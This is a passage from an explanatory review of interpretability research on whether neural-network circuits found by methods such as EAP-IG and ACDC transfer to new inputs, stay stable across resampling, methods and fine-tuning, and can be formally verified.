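They fitted the directions and the clusters to 1,000 training sequences. The third simplification doesn't depend on any data.

With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

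The third simplification matched the original model on both familiar and new patterns, so it would have passed a reasonable test of robustness. But on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, it had the opposite fault of being slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Passing a test on one kind of shift therefore didn't guarantee a match on another.

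The researchers repeated the test with larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one head at a time using the first method. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code. Agreement fell most when the models had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. On this task, simplifying a single head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

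One likely reason is that a simplification keeps whatever is prominent in familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a small network trained to detect one easy feature and one hard one. When its internal representation was reduced to two dimensions, the network still detected the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the representation had at least four dimensions. A simplification that looked perfect will therefore fail on new inputs that depend more on the hard feature.

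Circuit searches could make the same mistake. They usually keep the edges with the largest average effects on the discovery set, so they may drop edges that matter only for rare or difficult inputs. The bracket experiments don't show how often this happens in real circuits.

### Tests on newer models

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used GPT-2 small and two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Besides IOI and addition, the tasks were sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might read "The coin is in box A, the apple is in box B. Box A contains the". The variants changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, for example by replacing people's names with single letters.

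For each variant, Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They then ran each circuit on 200 prompts from another variant and compared its score with that of the variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
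|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of them, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The differences between tasks are more informative. Sequence completion transferred every time, while IOI rarely transferred in both directions.

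The failures varied widely in size. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in the list scored 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth, where the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on IOI sentences with three people scored 0.91 on sentences with added filler text. This counts as a failure because the circuit found on the filler-text sentences scored 0.98, though a user might well accept 0.91.

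More seriously, the criterion only detects scores that are too low. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on the most complex entity-binding prompts scored 1.98 on the simplest ones. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did. By the same rule, the IOI circuit would have passed on DoubleIO, because its score of 1.285 is higher than the new circuit's 0.77. Circuits therefore matched the model in fewer transfers than the table suggests.

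Circuits tend to transfer better from harder prompts to easier ones than from easier to harder. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on IOI sentences with two people scored 0.57 on sentences with three, while one found on three-person sentences scored 0.98 on two-person sentences. The other two models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Starting with the hardest expected inputs may therefore be sensible, provided one also checks for scores that are too high.

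Circuits didn't always transfer between the variants that looked most alike. Replacing names with letters in IOI sentences leaves the sentence structure unchanged, but circuits failed to transfer in either direction in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters.

### Does a wider discovery set solve the problem?

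Researchers could include more kinds of input when they search for a circuit. Rai and colleagues tried an extreme version of this by mixing two different tasks in equal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found only on addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than having no circuit. A circuit of the same size found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, as good as the circuit found only on addition. It scored 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found only on that task.

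A wider discovery set can improve faithfulness on the inputs it includes, but it may do this by combining several mechanisms in one circuit. For most of the mixtures, nearly all the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. The mixed circuit therefore gives little reason to expect a match on a third kind of input, which might use another mechanism. It is also harder to interpret, because readers can't tell from a high score that it contains two mechanisms.

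The proportion of each kind of input in the discovery set also matters. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found only on sequence completion scored below zero on IOI. It did as well on IOI as a dedicated circuit once IOI sentences made up 40% of the data. A group that makes up 1% of a discovery set could easily affect the averages too little for its edges to be included. In the X-ray example, adding a few children to a large set of adults might not produce a circuit that works for children.

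Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, this sorting used no labels and still put most examples of the two variants in different groups. It was much less reliable in subtler cases. Users would also need a way to decide which circuit applies to a new input, and none is established yet.

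Other evidence also suggests that a single circuit may not be enough. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports on circuits for individual sentences in GPT-2 small, using a subject–verb agreement task (choosing "is" or "are" after "The keys"). The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This could explain why a circuit fails on a new template, but different edges don't always mean different behaviour. Only a direct test can establish whether a circuit from one group matches the model on the other group's sentences.

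### Circuits that transferred well

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different shift, from common words to rare ones. The models' main task was to copy a sequence of unrelated tokens. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five open models in the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits from different bands contained different edges, but each worked about as well on the other bands as on its own. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

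To check that the test could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the test detected the difference in all six. This makes the positive result on frequency fairly convincing, but it concerns a narrow change, since the structure of the task stayed the same. It also mainly concerns how accurately the circuits do the task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) likewise reports circuit accuracy when it tests image circuits on shifted photographs, so neither set of results establishes that the circuits make the same mistakes as their models.

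Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that tests can overstate a circuit's accuracy. Many tests keep every outgoing edge from any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. This restores many edges that the search had removed, and it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A comparison between old and new inputs should therefore keep only the edges in the circuit.

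Circuits for addition also transferred well. Rai and colleagues found circuits for three verbal phrasings of addition problems in Llama-3.1-8B and ran each circuit on all three phrasings. Every score was between 0.96 and 1.03, so the circuits closely matched the model. The sequence-completion circuits transferred well in all three models too, although in GPT-2 small they scored only 0.70 to 0.89.

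However, these circuits are too large for a person to follow. The top 5% of edges is about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small and roughly 50,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. A small circuit that still matched the model on new inputs would be more useful as an explanation.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. They found it on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is", in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. They report that it also works on simple sentences, sentences with two kinds of relative clause, and natural text from Wikipedia.

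Their test differs from the usual measure of faithfulness. Instead of ablating the rest of the model, they left it running and changed only the circuit. For example, they processed "The key to the cabinet" but gave the circuit the activations it would have had for "The keys to the cabinet". If the circuit carries the information about number, the model should now prefer "are". They scored this as the share of the full effect of changing the subject:

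$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{plural}}}$$

Here $G$ is the average log ratio between the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. A score of 1 means that swapping the circuit's activations has the same effect as swapping the subject. They also mean-ablated the circuit to check whether the preference for the right verb disappeared.

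This is good evidence that the circuit controls agreement in several kinds of sentence, which matters for changing the model's behaviour or monitoring how it tracks number. It is weaker evidence that the circuit would reproduce the model's answers on its own, since the test never isolates it. Yao and colleagues also recomputed the mean-ablation averages for the new sentence types, so the ablation test doesn't quite test the old setup on new inputs.

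The subject-verb agreement circuit still matched the model when the researchers added relative clauses to the inputs, but indirect object identification (IOI) circuits failed when the only change was replacing names with letters. People therefore can't reliably predict whether a circuit will transfer between two inputs from how different the inputs look.

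## Is the same circuit found when the data, the method or the model changes?

Researchers can test a circuit by running it on new inputs, or by repeating the search and checking whether it finds the same edges. The repeated search often finds different edges, even when it uses more sentences of the same kind. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because very different sets of edges can reproduce a model's answers about equally well.

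### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. An edge has a definite effect on a single prompt:

$$s_e(x, x') = m(x;\, e \leftarrow x') - m(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's score on prompt $x$, such as the logit difference, and the first term is its score when edge $e$ carries the value it would have on the corrupted prompt $x'$. But a circuit is meant to explain a whole task, so researchers average the effect over $n$ prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages:

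$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i, x'_i)$$

Another sample of prompts gives slightly different averages, and therefore perhaps a different circuit.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the fast approximation from which EAP-IG was developed, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

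Averaging over $n$ prompts makes this less of a problem, because it divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. If an edge's effect has a true average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 100 prompts will usually be within 0.02 of the true average. That is accurate enough to separate a strong edge from a useless one, but not to choose between edges with true averages of 0.050 and 0.049 when the cut-off falls between them. Repeated searches should therefore find the same strongest edges but differ on those near the cut-off.

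### Changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search under three conditions. In the first, they used bootstrap resampling to make 100 new datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. In the second, they generated new prompts of the same type. In the third, they paraphrased the prompts, except for subject–verb agreement, where the sentences were too simple to paraphrase.

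The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits, then the circuit error (the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model gave different answers).

| Task and model | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67, 11% | 0.88, 3% | 0.89, 1% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39, 66% | 0.86, 15% | 0.88, 16% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34, 69% | 0.76, 22% | 0.74, 18% |
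| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42, 21% | 0.74, 24% | 0.64, 22% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33, 21% | 0.51, 18% | 0.85, 17% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00, 8% | 1.00, 6% | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66, 80% | 0.80, 77% | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69, 75% | 0.77, 74% | – |

The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small were fairly stable. They had about 20 edges each, and two circuits of that size with an overlap of 0.67 have about 16 edges in common. The perfect overlap for the agreement task in the same model is weak evidence of stability, because the standard settings gave a circuit with only one edge.

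The Llama circuits varied more, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. But many of these circuits were bad explanations of the model. Under resampling, the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the model on about two thirds of the inputs. Low overlap between unfaithful circuits doesn't establish that faithful circuits would also have few edges in common.

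Oddly, the average overlap was also lowest when the prompts were only resampled. On the five combinations of task and model tested under all three conditions, it was 0.43 for resampled prompts, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism survives a change of wording better than the exact edges survive sampling noise. But it would be strange if redrawing the same sentences disturbed a circuit more than rewriting them. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, which hardly seems enough to raise Llama's error on IOI from about 15% to 66%. The datasets probably differed in some other way, so the comparison between conditions isn't reliable.

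### Changing the method

The circuit found also depends on the search settings. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 10 edges and another gave one with 28. Their overlap was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges, yet their errors were similar, at 20% and 19%.

On IOI in the same model, five versions of the search with the same type of ablation gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 69%. The circuits may be interchangeable, or they may all be too small to do anything, in which case 69% is the error of a model with almost everything ablated. Testing an empty circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

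In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small depended on how much noise they added, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2. When they changed several choices at once, they got 125 circuits for one task, and no method consistently gave more similar circuits than the others.

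Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two algorithms on their token-copying task. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC circuits gave the right answer on 88% to 96% of prompts. EAP-IG circuits of the same size did so on 2% to 15%, although the method had good results on MIB. They note that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect into a working circuit. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy.

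*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers became steadily more stable as the number of images used to find them grew. This is what one would expect if sampling noise caused much of the instability.

Better edge scores may help too. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes CEAP, which multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 = 2, while CEAP gives (1 × 4) + (0 × 0) = 4, which is the edge's true effect. In tests on random samples of 1,000 prompts in four models, CEAP's circuits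 overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

CEAP doesn't remove the differences between circuits for different templates, however, which the paper attributes to the model and not to the search.

### Circuits for common and rare tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for common and rare tokens, which give the most detailed evidence of how circuits can differ in structure and still do the same job. For each model, they used five sets of tokens (the four frequency bands and a mixture) and three fresh samples of prompts for each set. A typical prompt has five random tokens, a target token, ten distractor tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model should respond with the target.

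| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

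Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated searches on the same band. Most of the structural difference between bands therefore came from noise in the search. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band. Even so, a circuit found on one sample of prompts was about as accurate on another sample as on the prompts used to find it.

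The unstable edges were mostly near the cut-off. When the researchers ranked edges by a separate measure, those that ACDC had selected for only one band tended to rank at or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size. The edges common to all the token sets ranked well above it.

The two right-hand columns of the table come from a transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five token sets. In Pythia-1.4B, these recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. They then added edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

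$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the edges' own band}}$$

Edges found only for rare tokens also contributed elsewhere. The ratio was 81% in the smallest model and between 93% and 97% in the others. It would have been near 0 if these edges did something specific to rare tokens. The same number of random edges added at most 3 points.

As a control, the researchers ran the same test on the six small transformers that used different components for two rules. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired only the copying rule, and disabling the MLP blocks after that layer impaired only the memorised one. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, and circuits from different rules had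 an overlap of 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control shows that the test can detect a complete change of mechanism, but not that it can detect a subtle one. An own-band advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test did find small advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these to resample ablation because they disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so there was little advantage left to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though not statistically significant. A small real difference between bands is therefore still possible.

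The good transfer had an exception in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits found on rarer tokens gave the right answer on 92% of prompts with common tokens, but circuits found on common tokens did so on only 72% of prompts with rarer ones. The circuits for rarer tokens were slightly larger, which may explain the difference. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. So the mechanism may be the same for all tokens, but a small circuit found on common tokens can leave out edges needed for rarer ones.

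"Interchangeable" here also refers mainly to average accuracy. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree in this way on 79% of prompts if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time. The reported figures are therefore no evidence that the circuits make the same mistakes, which someone would need to know before using either circuit to explain a particular mistake.

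### Counting edges the search removed

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most studies use source-level scoring rather than edge-level scoring. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges selected for the circuit, while source-level scoring restores every outgoing edge from the circuit's components, which can hide differences between circuits. For example, if a circuit includes a single edge from an attention head to a later MLP block, source-level scoring also restores that head's normal output to every other later component.

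Source-level scoring inflated accuracy by up to 85 points when applied to the edges common to all five token sets. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges alone gave the right answer on about 12% of prompts. Restoring all the other outgoing edges from the same components raised this to about 97%. The inflation was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points.

This affects comparisons between circuits as well as individual scores. If two searches choose the same heads but have no edges in common, source-level scoring still runs the same network for both and gives them the same score. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the circuits were equally good when neither would work with only its own edges.

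### Is low overlap a defect?

Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit found on a single dataset is statistically unreliable as an explanation if another sample of the same sentences gives different edges. They recommend that researchers report the average overlap between circuits and the variation in circuit error across resamples, as scientists in other fields report the uncertainty of an estimate. *Certified Circuits* addresses a similar concern, that a circuit may capture the quirks of its dataset rather than a concept, and offers a certificate that limits how much the circuit can change.

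Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits may express the same mechanism. When a model has several routes for the same information, a search for a circuit with few edges keeps only some of them, and a tiny difference in the prompts can determine which. On this view, a task has no single correct circuit, but the explanation of what the model computes may still be right.

A problem is non-identifiable when the evidence fits more than one answer and collecting more of the same evidence won't show which is correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study led by Méloux that demonstrated this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check exhaustively. For a single network, the study found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal states. The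 number of possible explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

This is a more serious problem than having two routes for the same information, because the competing explanations may make different predictions on new inputs. In the collapsed-lung classifier, for instance, one circuit might detect the lung and another the chest drain, and both could match the model on every X-ray in the test set. Editing the drain out of the images might show which explanation is right, but repeating the search on similar X-rays wouldn't.

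Overlap also can't show that shared components play the same role in both circuits. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a 2026 study by Franco and others found that the same IOI head can carry different internal signals for different prompt templates. Circuits with the same edges can therefore compute different things, and a difference in edges doesn't rule out that two circuits can compute the same thing.

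The purpose of a circuit determines which of these problems matter. A circuit with either of the two interchangeable groups of filters in the earlier example can predict the pneumonia model's scores. But auditors who use that circuit to explain one patient's diagnosis can say only that its filters were enough to produce the score, not that they were the only ones that could. A monitor that tracks only one group could miss a diagnosis that the other group produces.

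Redundancy can also make a repair fail, as with IOI's backup name movers, but not always. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 circuits from its model in turn, accuracy on the copying task fell to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. Each circuit apparently included something the model needed for the task, even though many of the circuits' edges differed. An engineer can run this removal test directly, however much the circuits overlap.

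A stable circuit is least reassuring in audits for hidden behaviour. It is some evidence that the search has found the main route through the network, but even 100 identical results can't rule out another route that never affects the model's answers on the auditors' inputs.

### When different circuits are a warning

Low overlap between circuits has so far looked like noise or harmless redundancy, but it may also be a sign that the model hasn't learned a general procedure. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) argues that a model that has learned one should use the same circuit for every version of the task, and that a model with a separate procedure for each version is likely to fail on new ones.

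Sun divides a task into groups, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and scores every edge separately in each group. A model is stable to degree $\varepsilon$ if

$$\inf_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is one way of dividing the task, $s$ and $s'$ are two randomly chosen groups, $c_s$ is the set of edge scores for group $s$, and $K$ measures how similarly the two sets rank the edges, with 1 for an identical ranking. In words, the average similarity has to exceed $\varepsilon$ for every division the researcher considers.

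Sun compared 64 groups of addition problems in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number. The groups fell into about five families. The model used noticeably different edges when the longer number came first than when it came second. Order doesn't affect a sum, so a model that understood addition would treat both versions alike. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the two versions sometimes differed by more than 20%.

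Another experiment tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions with and without brackets. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False", but phi-1.5 used different edges when they were present, and its performance fell by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its value, so a good model should process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its performance was steadier. Using the same edges is therefore desirable only when the correct procedure is the same.

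These experiments make it plausible that unstable circuits can be a warning sign of poor generalisation. They cover few tasks and models, as Sun acknowledges, and mostly show that instability and errors occur together. Sun also didn't run one group's circuit on another group's problems, so it isn't certain that the different edges did different things.

Researchers can combine these methods to investigate why overlap is low. They would first repeat the search on inputs of the same kind to measure how much the edges vary by chance. If circuits for two kinds of input overlap less than the circuits from these repeated searches, they would run each circuit on the other kind of input. Good transfer in both directions would suggest redundancy, while poor transfer would suggest either that the model handles the two kinds differently or that a circuit is missing edges needed for one of them.

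### Changing the model

A model usually changes after it goes on sale. For example, the company might fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prakash and others found in 2024 that fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits, for instance by adding a few attention heads. But the models in the 2024 study were already good at the tasks.

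Wang, Hu and colleagues chose mathematical tasks that models initially did poorly on, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and used EAP-IG to find a circuit at several stages of fine-tuning. Most components stayed in the circuit, but edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. The changes became smaller as training continued. The early layers changed least, and most of the edges added or removed were in the middle layers.

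New circuits in Pythia-1.4B matched the model reasonably well throughout, with faithfulness of at least 77%. Researchers can therefore find a circuit both before and after fine-tuning, but the circuit found before may not still work afterwards.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning by summing the changes in each edge's effect. Circuits shifted substantially even on tasks the models had already mastered. Connections involving attention heads changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. They conclude that an old circuit is a poor guide to which parts of a model to update, because the mechanism changes during the update.

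Some of this movement may be noise. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on different samples at the same stage of training, and the scores for attention were also less consistent in that test. In the frozen Pythia models, 75% to 93% of the edges specific to one frequency band also involved attention. So the edges that seem to move most during fine-tuning are of the type that varies most even when the model has not changed. A fair estimate of the movement would subtract the variation between repeated searches on the unchanged model.

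Circuits also change during the original training. Tigges and others (2024) studied this in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints (saved copies of a model) spanning 300 billion tokens of training. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithms for IOI and for naming the next item in a series were stable, although individual components changed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, in three models with about a billion parameters. Most of the final induction heads appear within roughly the first 1% of training. But the set of heads present when the circuit first forms overlaps with the final set by only about a third, because many early heads later lose the role and others acquire it.

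A short final phase of training can make a model much less reliant on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens and then on two alternative final datasets of about 51 billion curated tokens each, so the final phase was little more than 1% of the training. For nearly the whole main phase, the model depended heavily on its IOI circuit, the components that the search identified as important across IOI prompts. The circuit scored 50% to 70% for how necessary it was during that period, but only 9% to 13% after the final phase.

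Larger models seem to have less stable circuits, but this is partly because their circuits include a smaller share of the edges and so overlap less by chance. Circuits in Pythia-70M include about 31% of the edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.18. In Pythia-1.4B they include under 3%, and the overlap expected by chance is 0.014. The overlap between repeated searches is about 4 times chance in the small model and 27 times chance in the large one. Even so, there is more uncertainty in larger models about which particular edges belong in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the number of possible edges or the difficulty of the task.

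An explanation validated on one version of a model is therefore only a hypothesis about the next version. Suppose the company retrains its pneumonia model on Hospital B's X-rays. Even if a new search found a circuit with few of the old edges, the old explanation might still hold. A better test is to run the old circuit with the retrained model's weights and compare its scores with the full retrained model's, both on the original test X-rays and on those the hospital expects. The company would also have to repeat any removal test, since retraining could create a new route around filters that engineers had disabled.

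## Can the robustness of a circuit be proved?

Researchers can prove that some circuits are robust, but only for small networks or narrow meanings of "robust". These proofs provide certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that a stated property holds for every change within a stated bound. Two methods from 2026 certify different properties of circuits. One guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the model's when the pixels of an image change slightly. The other guarantees that a search keeps favouring the same components when someone edits a few examples in the discovery set, but not that the resulting circuit matches the model.

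### Circuits verified over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit as input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $T$ of the model's throughout a region around each chosen image $x_j$:

$$|M(z) - C(z)| \le T \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\|_\infty \le b$$

In their main tests, $M(z)$ and $C(z)$ are the scores that the model and the circuit give to the correct class, and $b$ is the most that any one pixel may change. The region contains infinitely many images, so sampling cannot cover it.

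Their other definition keeps the image fixed and varies the ablation. A circuit is patching-robust if

$$|M(x_j) - C(x_j \mid a(z))| \le T \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $a(z)$ stands for the outputs that the components outside the circuit have on image $z$. This definition avoids choosing between zero, mean and resample ablation by requiring a match under every replacement that a slightly changed image could produce.

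To prove either property, the researchers use a verifier. This is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, then tries to prove that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the model and the circuit into one:

1. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full model and feed the same image to both.
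2. They define the forbidden output as a gap of more than $T$ between the two scores.
3. The verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron could take over the whole region. For example, if $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, a neuron that computes $2x - y$ must give between 0.6 and 1.1.
4. From these ranges it calculates a range for the gap. If the gap can't exceed $T$, the circuit passes. If the range is too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular neuron is active, and calculates a narrower range for each.

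For patching robustness, the two copies receive different images, and the components outside the circuit take their outputs from the full model's copy.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the tolerance. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also ran the search checking the gap only on the chosen images, which is closer to what ACDC does. They ran at least 100 searches per network, each using three test images. The last two columns give averages without and with verification.

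| Network's task | Components | Input-robust without verification | Circuit size | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23 s, 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31 s, 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11 s, 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 s, 180 s |

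The search never removes a component without a proof, so all the verified circuits were robust. They needed only about one to three more components than the unverified ones. But a search on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

A circuit fails if even one image anywhere in the region exceeds the tolerance, however slightly, so the low percentages don't mean that unverified circuits fail on most slightly altered images. The unverified search keeps removing components until it can't remove another without exceeding the tolerance on its three images. Many of its circuits therefore probably end up close to the limit, where a small change can push them over.

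Circuits found with ordinary ablation did somewhat better on patching robustness, with between 33% and 63% passing. Neither zero nor mean ablation was consistently better. The CIFAR-10 results are the least informative because those circuits kept about 65 of 72 filters, leaving little to ablate. The verifier also ran out of time on 31% of CIFAR-10 cases, and the percentages exclude these cases.

Hadad and colleagues also want their circuits to be as small as possible, and removing components one at a time doesn't guarantee this. They give the example of a network that computes

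$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two terms cancel, so the third would be enough. But removing any single term changes the output for positive $x$, so the search keeps all three. They prove that this can't happen if adding components to a matching circuit never spoils the match. Ordinary faithfulness doesn't have this property, but input and patching robustness together do under certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of component outputs from different images could also come from a single image in the region. That is a strong assumption for a real network.

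### Why these certificates don't yet cover real shifts

The largest of these networks has 72 components, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Exact verification is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows extremely fast with network size. Hadad and colleagues expect their approach to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

The permitted changes are also far smaller than those that snow on the road or a new hospital scanner would cause. For CIFAR-10, $b$ was 0.015, which is about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For traffic signs, $b$ was 0.001, or about a quarter of one step.

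Faster computers would solve only part of this problem, because a larger region also requires a larger circuit. When Hadad and colleagues raised $b$ from 0.005 to 0.05 on MNIST, the average verified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, raising $b$ from 0.005 to 0.01 gave circuits that averaged 7.9 of the 8 filters. The whole network always passes verification because it matches itself, so a circuit certified for a large region may include nearly all of the network and explain almost nothing.

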